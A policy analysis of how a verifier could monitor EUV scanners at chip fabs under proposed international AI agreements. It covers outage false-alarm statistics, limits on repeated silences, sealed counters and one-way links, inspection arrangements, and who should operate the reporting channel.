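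Repairs often don't follow this pattern. Someone restarts a server and most outages end quickly, so an outage that has already lasted a day probably has a cause that is hard to fix. A Pareto distribution allows for this:

P(D > T) = (d/T)^α

Here d is the shortest outage counted, and a smaller α makes very long outages more common. The average of a Pareto distribution is αd/(α − 1), so if d is one hour and α is 1.2, the average outage is again six hours. The fleet would have about 28 false alarms a year with a 24-hour threshold and 7.4 with a 72-hour threshold.

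The two assumptions give similar results after one day and very different ones after three. If a link has already been down for 24 hours, the chance that it will still be down at 72 hours is about one in 3,000 under the exponential assumption and 27% under the Pareto.

Evidence from electricity networks favours long tails. *Typical models of the distribution system restoration process* (Ahmad and Dobson, 2026) analyses records of more than 74,000 power outages from four American utilities and calls exponential repair times an ad hoc assumption. In events with at least two overlapping outages, the time from the first repair to the last had Pareto-like tails, with exponents between 1.58 and 1.90. If link outages had the same exponents and still averaged six hours, a 72-hour threshold would produce between 2.7 and 5.1 false alarms a year. The assumed exponent of 1.2 may therefore be somewhat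 pessimistic.

Ahmad and Dobson attribute the heavy tail to pooling small and large events. For events of a given size, lengths roughly follow a lognormal distribution, a skewed curve with fewer extreme values than a Pareto. A fab's outages would probably be a similar mixture of quick restarts and occasional malware shutdowns.

Another possible reason is a shortage of repair staff. *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (2023) suggests that very long outages arise when operators split limited maintenance staff among many faults. A fab in an emergency would presumably repair its production tools before the verifier's link.

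X-FAB's shutdown is further evidence against the exponential assumption. If outage lengths were exponentially distributed with a mean of six hours, the fleet of 314 scanners would have an eight-day outage about once every 60 billion years. X-FAB did not announce how long its vendors' links were down, but all its IT systems were halted, so the links could plausibly have been down for about that long.

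The exponential curves fitted in the Facebook study show how average repair time varies between nodes. They do not describe the individual outages at any one node, so they do not support the exponential assumption. The averages ranged from 1 hour to 608 hours, so long outages were normal in at least some places.

Even if all outage lengths followed an exponential distribution, the figure of 0.008 false alarms a year would depend heavily on the average outage length. If outages averaged 12 hours instead of six, a 72-hour threshold would produce 3.1 false alarms a year across the fleet.

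### How many alarms would be real?

Let R be the number of real cut-offs a year. If the alarm always detects them, the share of alarms that are real is

R / (R + A)

One real cut-off a decade makes R equal to 0.1. The table also includes a case in which outage lengths follow a lognormal distribution, which *How long is a resilience event in a transmission system?* (2022) fitted to power restoration times. This case assumes that half of all outages end within three hours, while the average stays at six hours.

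| Lengths of outages | False alarms a year at 24 hours | False alarms a year at 72 hours | Share of 72-hour alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 23 | 0.008 | 93% |
| Lognormal | 49 | 4.4 | 2% |
| Pareto, exponent 1.2 | 28 | 7.4 | 1% |

After the same wait, an alarm could be nearly conclusive or nearly worthless, and a verifier who knew only that scanners lost contact four times a year for an average of six hours could not tell which. With a 24-hour wait, it hardly matters which of the three cases applies, because fewer than one alarm in 200 would be real in any of them.

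The base rate is as uncertain as the tail. If a real cut-off happened every year instead of every decade, about 12% of the 72-hour alarms would be real under the Pareto assumption. Network data can't show the correct rate, because it depends on how often governments or companies would try to cheat.

The calculation also assumes that every scanner has the same constant outage rate. It counts only violations that cause a silence longer than the threshold, so it leaves out a fab that disconnects briefly or sends forged data over an open link.

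### When a whole site goes silent

So far each scanner has failed independently, but scanners in one fab share a gateway, a power supply and a network team. Suppose instead that the 314 scanners stand at 20 sites, and that every innocent outage silences a whole site. Each site still has four a year, with the same Pareto tail. The number of false alarm events at 72 hours is then

20 × 4 × 0.0059 ≈ 0.5 a year

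About 17% of alarm events would now be real, up from 1%. Each scanner still goes silent just as often, but the silences now come about 16 at a time, so the verifier investigates one event instead of 16.

Twenty is a plausible number of sites. *EUV Industrialization* (Maas, Lercel and colleagues, 2023), a set of ASML conference slides, includes a map that labels 19 existing or planned locations for EUV scanners. Two labels, for TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in Korea, each cover several sites, but some of the planned fabs may not have opened. With 40 sites, the fleet would have about 0.9 false alarm events a year, and about 10% of all alarm events would be real.

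Some outages would hit only one scanner, for example when its own computer crashed. If the four yearly outages were a mixture of single and site-wide failures, there would be between 0.5 and 7.4 false alarm events. If one scanner went silent while the others in its fab kept reporting, it would deserve a closer look, because a broken gateway could not explain the silence.

Several sites can also go silent for the same reason. X-FAB closed all six of its sites at once, and an older data sheet for the system now owned by PDF Solutions lists network hubs in only three places, including Taiwan. A failure at the Taiwan hub could silence several compliant fabs. The verifier should therefore look for a shared cause before contacting each site separately.

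The verifier should still require records from every scanner after a site-wide outage, because a dishonest fab could unplug its whole gateway to hide what one scanner was doing.

### What a fab could do in three days

A longer threshold reduces false alarms but gives a fab more time. Maas and colleagues report that ASML demonstrated 185 wafers an hour on its NXE:3600D scanner. In 72 hours such a machine could make at most

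72 × 185 = 13,320 exposures

At 20 exposures each, that is enough for about 670 wafers. If each wafer had room for 60 AI chips, as in earlier examples, the wafers would produce about 40,000 chips before defects.

Scanners in working fabs are slower. The same slides list the record for one machine as just over 3,000 wafers in a day, and just over 2,900 a day averaged over a week. Even at the record daily rate, a scanner would make only about 9,000 exposures in three days. The newer NXE:3800E would raise the ceiling by about a fifth.

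The number of scanners makes more difference. The average site in this example has about 16. If all of them ran at full speed during a three-day silence, they could make enough exposures for more than 10,000 wafers. The fab would also need enough etching tools, materials and staff to keep up, so most sites would fall well short of this.

A fab could not finish 670 new wafers during one three-day silence, because each wafer returns to the scanner many times over several months. During the silence, it could expose one layer on thousands of wafers, or one or two layers on wafers it had been processing openly. To make undeclared chips from start to finish, the fab would have to hide exposures repeatedly. The verifier would have more than one chance to notice, provided it kept track of silences too short to set off the alarm.

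A 24-hour threshold would reduce the ceiling to 4,440 exposures, or about 220 wafers per scanner. Under the Pareto assumption, it would also raise false alarms across the fleet from 7.4 to 28 a year, or from 0.5 to 1.8 events a year if outages affected whole sites. If the agreement counted silent hours against a production quota, as American rules count missing emissions data against power plants, the verifier could accept a longer threshold.

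### Limiting repeated silences

A fab that knew the 72-hour threshold could disconnect a scanner for 71 hours, reconnect it for one hour and start again. The scanner would be disconnected almost 99% of the time without triggering the alarm.

A limit on total silence would close this loophole. Suppose the agreement allowed each scanner 100 hours of unexplained silence a year, about four times the 24 hours expected from innocent outages. A fab could then hide at most 18,500 exposures per scanner, enough for about 925 wafers.

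How often honest fabs would exceed the limit also depends on the tail. Under the exponential assumption, this would happen about once every three years across the fleet. Under the Pareto assumption, about five scanners a year would exceed the limit because of a single long outage, and others would exceed it through several shorter ones. The verifier could subtract any outage for which it later received complete records, so an honest fab with a bad network would not use up its allowance.

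### Declared maintenance and site baselines

Fabs could declare some outages in advance. Samsung's shutdown in Austin shows that they can do this even in an emergency, if they get enough warning. If fabs declared half of the site-wide outages that last more than 72 hours, and the verifier excused them, false alarms would fall to about 0.24 a year and the share of alarms that are real would rise from 17% to 30%.

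This works only if violators can't use the same excuse. If half of the real cut-offs also happened during declared maintenance, the real share would fall back to 17%, and the verifier would miss half the violations.

The verifier could also set a threshold for each site based on its history. Suppose outages average two hours at sites with half of the scanners and 10 hours at sites with the other half, so the overall average is still six hours. Suppose also that outage lengths at each site follow the exponential pattern. A single 72-hour threshold would then give about 0.5 false alarms a year, nearly all from the sites with longer outages. If the verifier instead waited 12 times each site's average, the thresholds would be 24 hours and five days, and false alarms would fall back to 0.008 a year. The alarm would also be three times as fast at the sites with two-hour averages.

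But site baselines give a fab a longer threshold if its connection is poor. A fab planning a violation could neglect its gateway for a year, accumulate long outages and get a five-day threshold. To prevent this, the agreement could set a maximum threshold for all sites and require fabs to fix unreliable links. It could also base the thresholds only on outages whose cause someone outside the fab had confirmed.

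### Checking the records afterwards

If 90% of the long innocent outages ended with the scanner sending a complete, digitally signed record, about 0.05 innocent site-wide events a year would remain unexplained. If there were also one real cut-off a decade that left no acceptable record, about 68% of the unexplained gaps would be real cut-offs.

Backfilling helps the verifier dismiss innocent alarms, but it does not make the alarm faster, because the records arrive only after the link comes back. A fab that had cheated would have to deliver records showing the extra exposures, withhold them, or forge them, so the check is only as good as the protection of the counter and its signing key.

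### Matching the response to the evidence

A low share of real alarms is a problem only when the response is burdensome or could do harm. If the verifier responded to each 72-hour alarm with a phone call, 7.4 calls a year would be trivial, even if 99% of the silences had innocent causes. An inspection would cost much more, and a public accusation might damage the agreement.

The verifier could therefore take stronger action the longer a silence lasted. The table uses the 20-site example with the Pareto tail, and assumes that a real cut-off lasts long enough to reach every stage.

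| Length of silence | False alarm events a year | Share that are real | Most exposures by one scanner | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 1.8 | 5% | 4,440 | Call the fab and check for network faults |
| 72 hours | 0.5 | 17% | 13,320 | Ask for the scanner's stored wafer count |
| 14 days | 0.07 | 57% | 62,160 | Visit the site |

An innocent outage would lead to a visit about once every 13 years. If ASML's engineers were already at the fab for maintenance, one of them could perhaps confirm the scanner's count within a day, which would be much faster than sending an inspector.

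If the verifier waited two weeks to visit, a single scanner could make the EUV exposures for about 3,100 wafers in that time. Each stage's delay should therefore be a maximum. If a fab refused to provide the stored count on the third day, the verifier would have a refusal as well as a silence to act on, and could ask to visit at once.

### Data that would replace the assumptions

ASML may already have much of the data the verifier would need. If it can detect every lost connection in its EUV fleet, as it claims, it presumably logs when connections fail and return. The verifier would need the start and end of each outage, its cause, the other machines it affected, and whether the missing records arrived later. The fabs would have to add their planned maintenance and policy closures, and PDF Solutions could supply the history of its servers.

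One year of records would probably not be enough. Under the Pareto assumption, about 0.6% of outages last more than 72 hours, but they account for about 43% of all downtime. Records from a year without an outage that long would make the network look much more reliable than it is. In the 20-site example, the fleet has one about every two years, so a decade of records might contain five. Fabs that use only DUV scanners could add outages to the sample if their networks are similar.

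The verifier could run drills to test how well the alarm detects real cut-offs. A fab would disconnect a scanner on a date unknown to the people watching the data, and the verifier would measure how long they took to notice, find the cause and obtain the stored count. Some drills should imitate a broken gateway, since a dishonest fab would probably do the same. A few dozen such tests would make it much easier to assess ASML's claim that it can detect disconnections.

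### Scanners with no link to lose

The formula counts interruptions, so it applies only to a link that normally works. If a scanner has always been behind an air gap, or a servicing ban has permanently disconnected it, its silence exceeds every threshold, so the alarm would sound once and stay on.

If 30 of the 314 scanners had no connection, leaving them out of the calculation would reduce expected false alarms at 72 hours from 7.4 to 6.7 a year under the first Pareto estimate. The alarm would appear to have improved, but only because the verifier was watching fewer machines.

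The problem could be much larger for the 300 or so immersion scanners in China, because it isn't publicly known which of them report to ASML. If none did, a 72-hour alarm would produce about 300 alerts in its first week and no new ones afterwards. The verifier would first have to find out which scanners had a working link, and would need another way to count the wafers printed by the rest.

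## Proposed AI agreements and fabs without a live link

Three proposed AI agreements would put chip fabs under monitoring, but their provisions on fabs don't call for live data from scanners. They rely on inspectors, cameras, audits and the tracking of finished chips, all of which could work at a fab with no outside connection. The proposals leave most practical terms for later, including what a fab would have to record and who would collect those records.

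### What the proposals require of a fab

Scher and Thiergart want inspectors to check that a fab has the capacity it claims and isn't making or shipping chips without authorization. The inspectors would use cameras, interview employees and audit the fab's inventory. Scher and Thiergart think governments could arrange this within a year. They also propose a register of production facilities and a documented chain of custody for components. They estimate that fewer than 20 facilities make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors would have few places to visit. But they assume that governments badly want an agreement, and companies such as TSMC would still have to let the inspectors in.

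The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would track each AI chip from the fab through testing, packaging and sale to installation in a declared data centre. If a fab's AI chips cannot be tracked, or the tracking is not yet set up, the fab would have to stop making them until a new Coalition Technical Body accepts the arrangements. The draft leaves the monitoring methods to a future annex, which could require scanner data.

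*How to Catch a GPU* adopts the same halt and describes it as feasible because so few fabs exist. It also compares eight proposals, six of which include tracking chip production but only three of which include fab inspections. The draft treaty isn't one of those three, although its provisions for inspecting suspected sites could presumably apply to a fab. Relying on tracking alone is risky because it starts with the chips a fab reports. If a fab prints extra wafers and keeps them off its books, nobody will know to track those chips, but a count of scanner passes could reveal the extra work.

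### Vetoes over halts and inspections

The threat of a halt gives an isolated fab a strong reason to accept some kind of check, but a rival government could abuse that threat. The draft treaty puts the technical body under an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, and either country can veto the body's decisions. If the body accepted monthly records from an air-gapped Chinese fab, Washington could veto the decision and keep the fab from making AI chips. Beijing could do the same to an American fab. The agreement could prevent this by listing acceptable offline arrangements in advance, so that neither government could reject a fab that followed them.

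A government could also veto inspections of its own fabs, because inspecting a suspected site requires the consent of the whole council. Beijing, for example, could block an inspection of a Chinese fab. If the council approved an inspection, the host would have 24 hours to open the site. During that time, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.

The draft also lets any member raise a concern about another member, which then has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. Nobody can veto the concern, so raising one would probably be the first step after a scanner stopped reporting. If the scanner ran at 220 wafers an hour for those five days, it could make 26,400 passes, enough for the EUV layers of 1,320 wafers.

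The halt covers only AI chips. A fab could keep making phone chips on the same scanners, so a busy scanner would not prove a breach. The draft's commentary suggests recognising AI chips by features such as their large amount of high-bandwidth memory, but a packaging plant adds that memory after the scanners have finished.

### Ways to check an isolated fab

| Method | What it shows | How late | Secrets at risk | Who must consent |
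|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed local record | Wafer passes by each scanner | Up to the time between collections | Output totals | Fab, host state and probably the vendor |
| One-way outbound link | The same totals, and whether the counter is working | Minutes to a day | Output totals and anything hidden in the messages | Fab, host state and probably the vendor |
| Resident inspectors | Which machines are present and whether seals are intact | Hours | Factory layout, customers' names, conversations | Fab and host state |
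| Sealed cameras | Wafers entering a scanner, or anyone opening it | Until someone collects the footage | Staff, labels and nearby machines | Fab and host state |
| Power meter on a scanner | Whether it is on, and roughly how busy | Until someone reads the meter | Working hours | Fab and host state |
| Materials records | Roughly how many wafers the fab could have started | Weeks or months | Purchases and suppliers | Suppliers and their governments |

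A counter sealed to the scanner would keep the local record by detecting each wafer pass and storing an hourly total. Each entry would carry a digital signature and a short code computed from the entry before it, so deleting or changing an old entry would leave a mismatch. ASML would probably have to help find a signal that the fab could not suppress.

Inspectors collecting the record would need to examine only the counter and its seals. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests similarly limited inspections of data centres. To protect trade secrets, inspectors could just check randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with the remote monitoring.

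A one-way link, often called a data diode, is typically an optical fibre with a light source at the fab's end and only a light detector at the other. Nothing can travel back along it, so it can't bring in a virus or a command to stop the scanner. The fab no longer has a strict air gap, but it keeps much of the protection. The verifier can't ask the counter to resend a lost message, so each message should give a running total. If Tuesday's message is lost, Wednesday's will still include Tuesday's passes.

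The fab might worry that the messages also carried process data. Its security staff could read the totals, but a digital signature looks like random digits, and the counter's maker might have found a way to hide data in it. A common type of signature is 64 bytes long, so one message a day could leak at most about 23 kilobytes a year through its signatures. A heartbeat message every minute could leak 1,440 times as much, so a fab might accept a daily total but refuse a heartbeat. A one-way link can also break, which would bring back the problem of false alarms.

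Resident inspectors would notice changes sooner than visiting inspectors would. The draft treaty cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations two inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant. Stationing two at each of 20 fab sites would take 40 people. They couldn't watch every scanner around the clock, so they would probably spend much of their time checking counters and seals. They would also see and hear far more than a counter records, which would worry a company like TSMC, whose employees have stolen its secrets before.

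A fab could keep inspectors outside instead. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors watched the gates of former missile factories for up to 13 years. They could weigh vehicles large enough to carry a missile and x-ray some of them, but they could not enter the factories. Chips are much easier to smuggle than missiles. A standard carrier of 25 wafers fits in a car, and at 60 chips per wafer it would hold 1,500 chips. Inspectors who found one would have trouble telling from the outside what the chips were for.

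Cameras can provide an independent check on the counter. At 220 wafers an hour, a scanner needs a full carrier about every seven minutes, so a camera aimed at the loading door would show roughly how much work the scanner had done. The IAEA already uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites, according to figures quoted in the draft. A fab's operator would want the camera's view to be narrow enough to exclude labels and neighbouring machines.

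*How to Catch a GPU* lists fabs among the industrial sites that draw steady power day and night, so a verifier checking power use would need a meter on each scanner.

A verifier could do some checks on materials without the fab's consent, by asking its suppliers how many blank wafers it had bought. But a fab could stockpile wafers or buy from an undeclared supplier. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that raw materials are specific enough to AI chips to be worth tracking. High-bandwidth memory might be a better target, because few companies make it and advanced AI chips need a lot of it.

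### A fab that hands over its records once a month

Suppose the earlier hypothetical fab refuses every outside connection but accepts a sealed counter on each of its five scanners. The fab declared 600,000 EUV passes a month, at 20 passes per wafer. Each counter has a battery and a power meter, and inspectors collect the records every 30 days.

| What happens | What the inspectors find | Does it still matter? |
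|---|---|---|
| A virus shuts down the fab's network for four days | Complete hourly totals | No |
| One scanner stops for 60 hours for a repair | 60 entries of zero passes and low power use | No |
| One counter records nothing for 50 hours | A gap long enough for 11,000 passes | Yes |
| Someone breaks a counter's seal | Totals that someone may have changed | Yes |
| The fab turns the inspectors away | Nothing | Yes, from that day |
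| An undeclared sixth scanner runs all month | Nothing unusual | Yes, but the record can't reveal it |

Verification no longer depends on whether the fab's network is working. A missing network signal would have been ambiguous for the first two events in the table, but the record explains both. The 50-hour gap remains suspicious because the counter had its own battery and should have kept recording through a power cut. The scanner could have made up to 11,000 passes during the gap, enough for the EUV layers of 550 wafers. If a sealed camera showed only 80 carriers entering the scanner in that time, the maximum would fall to 2,000 passes, enough for 100 wafers.

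The main drawback is delay. If the fab began cheating just after a collection, the inspectors might not know for 30 days. Its scanners could make 792,000 passes in that time, and the 192,000 it had not declared would be enough for the EUV layers of 9,600 wafers. But finishing an advanced chip takes months, so most of those wafers would still be inside the fab when the inspectors returned. Wafers that were already half-finished when the agreement began would be an exception, and the inspectors would have to count them at the start.

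Monthly collection would therefore be fast enough to catch most undeclared production before anyone could use the chips. If a fab declared its wafers but planned to divert the finished chips, scanner counts would not reveal the diversion, however often they were collected.

The alarm would be a missed collection instead of a lost signal. With 20 sites, inspectors would make about 240 collections a year. If bad weather or late visas delayed 1% of them, the verifier would have two or three innocent delays a year, and it could resolve most of them by sending someone a few days later. If the fab refused a second visit too, it would be hard for the fab to attribute that to a network fault.

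The agreement could also allow a scanner to keep running only if its record is handed over. Scher and Thiergart describe operating licences for AI chips that an inspector could carry to an air-gapped data centre on a drive, and that would be renewed only if the chips reported their activity. Inspectors could likewise bring a scanner's next licence when they collected its record. Each licence should last a few weeks longer than the interval between visits, or a cancelled flight could stop a compliant fab. Scher and Thiergart think a version built on existing AI chips would be very unlikely to resist a determined state without extra protection such as cameras, and a licence added to an old scanner might be just as vulnerable.

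### Who should run the channel

*How to Catch a GPU* leaves open who would operate its controls. For scanner records, the main candidates are the vendor, the host government and an international body.

ASML already has much of what verification would require. It can receive files through a gateway at most advanced fabs, and its engineers would be hard to fool with a forged log. Even at an air-gapped fab, they may already carry files out on a drive, so adding a wafer count would change little. A new inspectorate would need years to develop the same expertise.

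The objection is that ASML answers to the Dutch government, which is under American pressure, and to its paying customers. Governments might push ASML to share more than the agreement allowed, and its sales staff might prefer to overlook a gap at an important fab. ASML's channel also wouldn't cover scanners from Nikon or a Chinese maker.

Customers outside China might also worry about politics. In 2026 Kritika Maheshwari and Otto Barten, who also co-wrote *How to Catch a GPU*, called for ASML to sell its most advanced scanners only to organizations that respect the rule of law and develop AI safely under democratic control. In *You can't address AI's risks by banning ASML's exports*, van Gerven (2026) wrote that their main target was Elon Musk's planned chip venture, Terafab, and replied that only international agreements can restrain AI meaningfully. If ASML had to judge its customers this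 way, a fab could reasonably fear that records it shared under an agreement would affect its next order.

The host government can order a fab to cooperate, and the fab may trust it more than it trusts foreigners. But Scher and Thiergart assume that the most serious cheats would be governments, perhaps spending billions of dollars to evade the checks. A host that ran the channel alone would be reporting on itself. The host could safely carry the sealed records, because the signatures would reveal any changes, but it could still withhold them, as Iran did with its camera recordings.

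An international body would be more neutral, but it might not keep the records private. The draft treaty requires its technical body to give everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. TSMC's wafer counts would therefore reach Beijing, and SMIC's would reach Washington. The counters should add up the totals inside the fab and leave any detailed logs there, so that the body has only the totals to share.

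Setting up such a body could also take a long time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes that the IAEA had no model agreement on inspections until the early 1970s, 13 years after its founding. Taiwan, where TSMC has most of its fabs, would need a special arrangement. It isn't a party to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, but it admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. The draft treaty's commentary suggests copying that agreement.

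Dividing the work is probably better than choosing one operator. ASML could install and test the counters, the host could escort the inspectors, and the international body could collect the records and check the signatures. The host would still have to trust that nobody had built a hidden function into the counters. Scher and Thiergart suggest testing a few randomly chosen AI chips for this kind of problem, and the same method would work for the counters. If ten of 100 counters had a hidden function, and the host took apart 20 at random, it would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one. If only one counter had been altered, the chance would be 20%.

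ASML's staff could also report violations without running the channel. The draft protects whistleblowers who work for suppliers and cancels any confidentiality agreement that would stop them from reporting a violation. An engineer who came to repair one scanner and saw an undeclared one beside it could tell the inspectors. Fabs might then be more reluctant to let ASML's engineers in, so besides protecting the engineers, the agreement would have to require fabs to admit them.

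### A duty to connect and permission to repair

If an agreement required fabs to stay connected, a fab could breach it through no fault of its own. The computer that sends its data might fail, and the Dutch or American government might refuse ASML an export licence for the replacement. The government that refused the licence could then cite the breach as grounds for sanctions. Such an agreement should therefore also oblige governments to license the work that keeps the connection running.

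The draft treaty has no provision for servicing. It requires the Executive Council to approve by consensus every transfer of AI chipmaking equipment between members. It doesn't specify whether spare parts count as equipment, but if they do, Washington and Beijing might both have to approve each replacement pump or circuit board. National law could also block servicing. The MATCH Act, for example, would require a licence at some Chinese fabs even for diagnosing a fault remotely. Governments would have to permit servicing in their own export rules, perhaps through a standing licence for each fab covered by the agreement.

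A narrow licence could cover only the counter and its connection. The fab could then meet its obligations without getting help to print more chips, which would make the licence easier for Washington to accept. But the fab would gain little from staying connected. When the scanner itself broke down, the fab's own technicians would have to repair it, and they might disturb the counter or replace the parts it relied on.

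A broader licence would let ASML keep the scanner working at its declared capacity, giving the fab a reason to cooperate. The licence would probably have to exclude upgrades, since the draft restricts research that advances the manufacture of AI chips. Officials would need a detailed list of permitted parts and software, because a single update might both fix a fault and make the scanner faster.

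Critics could object that repairs would preserve a rival's ability to make advanced chips. This matters less while the agreement limits production and inspectors can check the count, but a country might later withdraw with its scanners in good condition. The draft would require a country that withdraws to give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its advanced chipmaking equipment. However, its commentary acknowledges that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it left the non-proliferation treaty. A government that thinks withdrawal is likely may therefore prefer the narrow licence, even though it gives the fab less reason to stay connected.

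Under either licence, the duty to connect should end if a government withdraws permission to service the connection. The agreement could require 90 days' notice of the withdrawal, which would give ASML's engineers time to install and test sealed counters before they had to leave.
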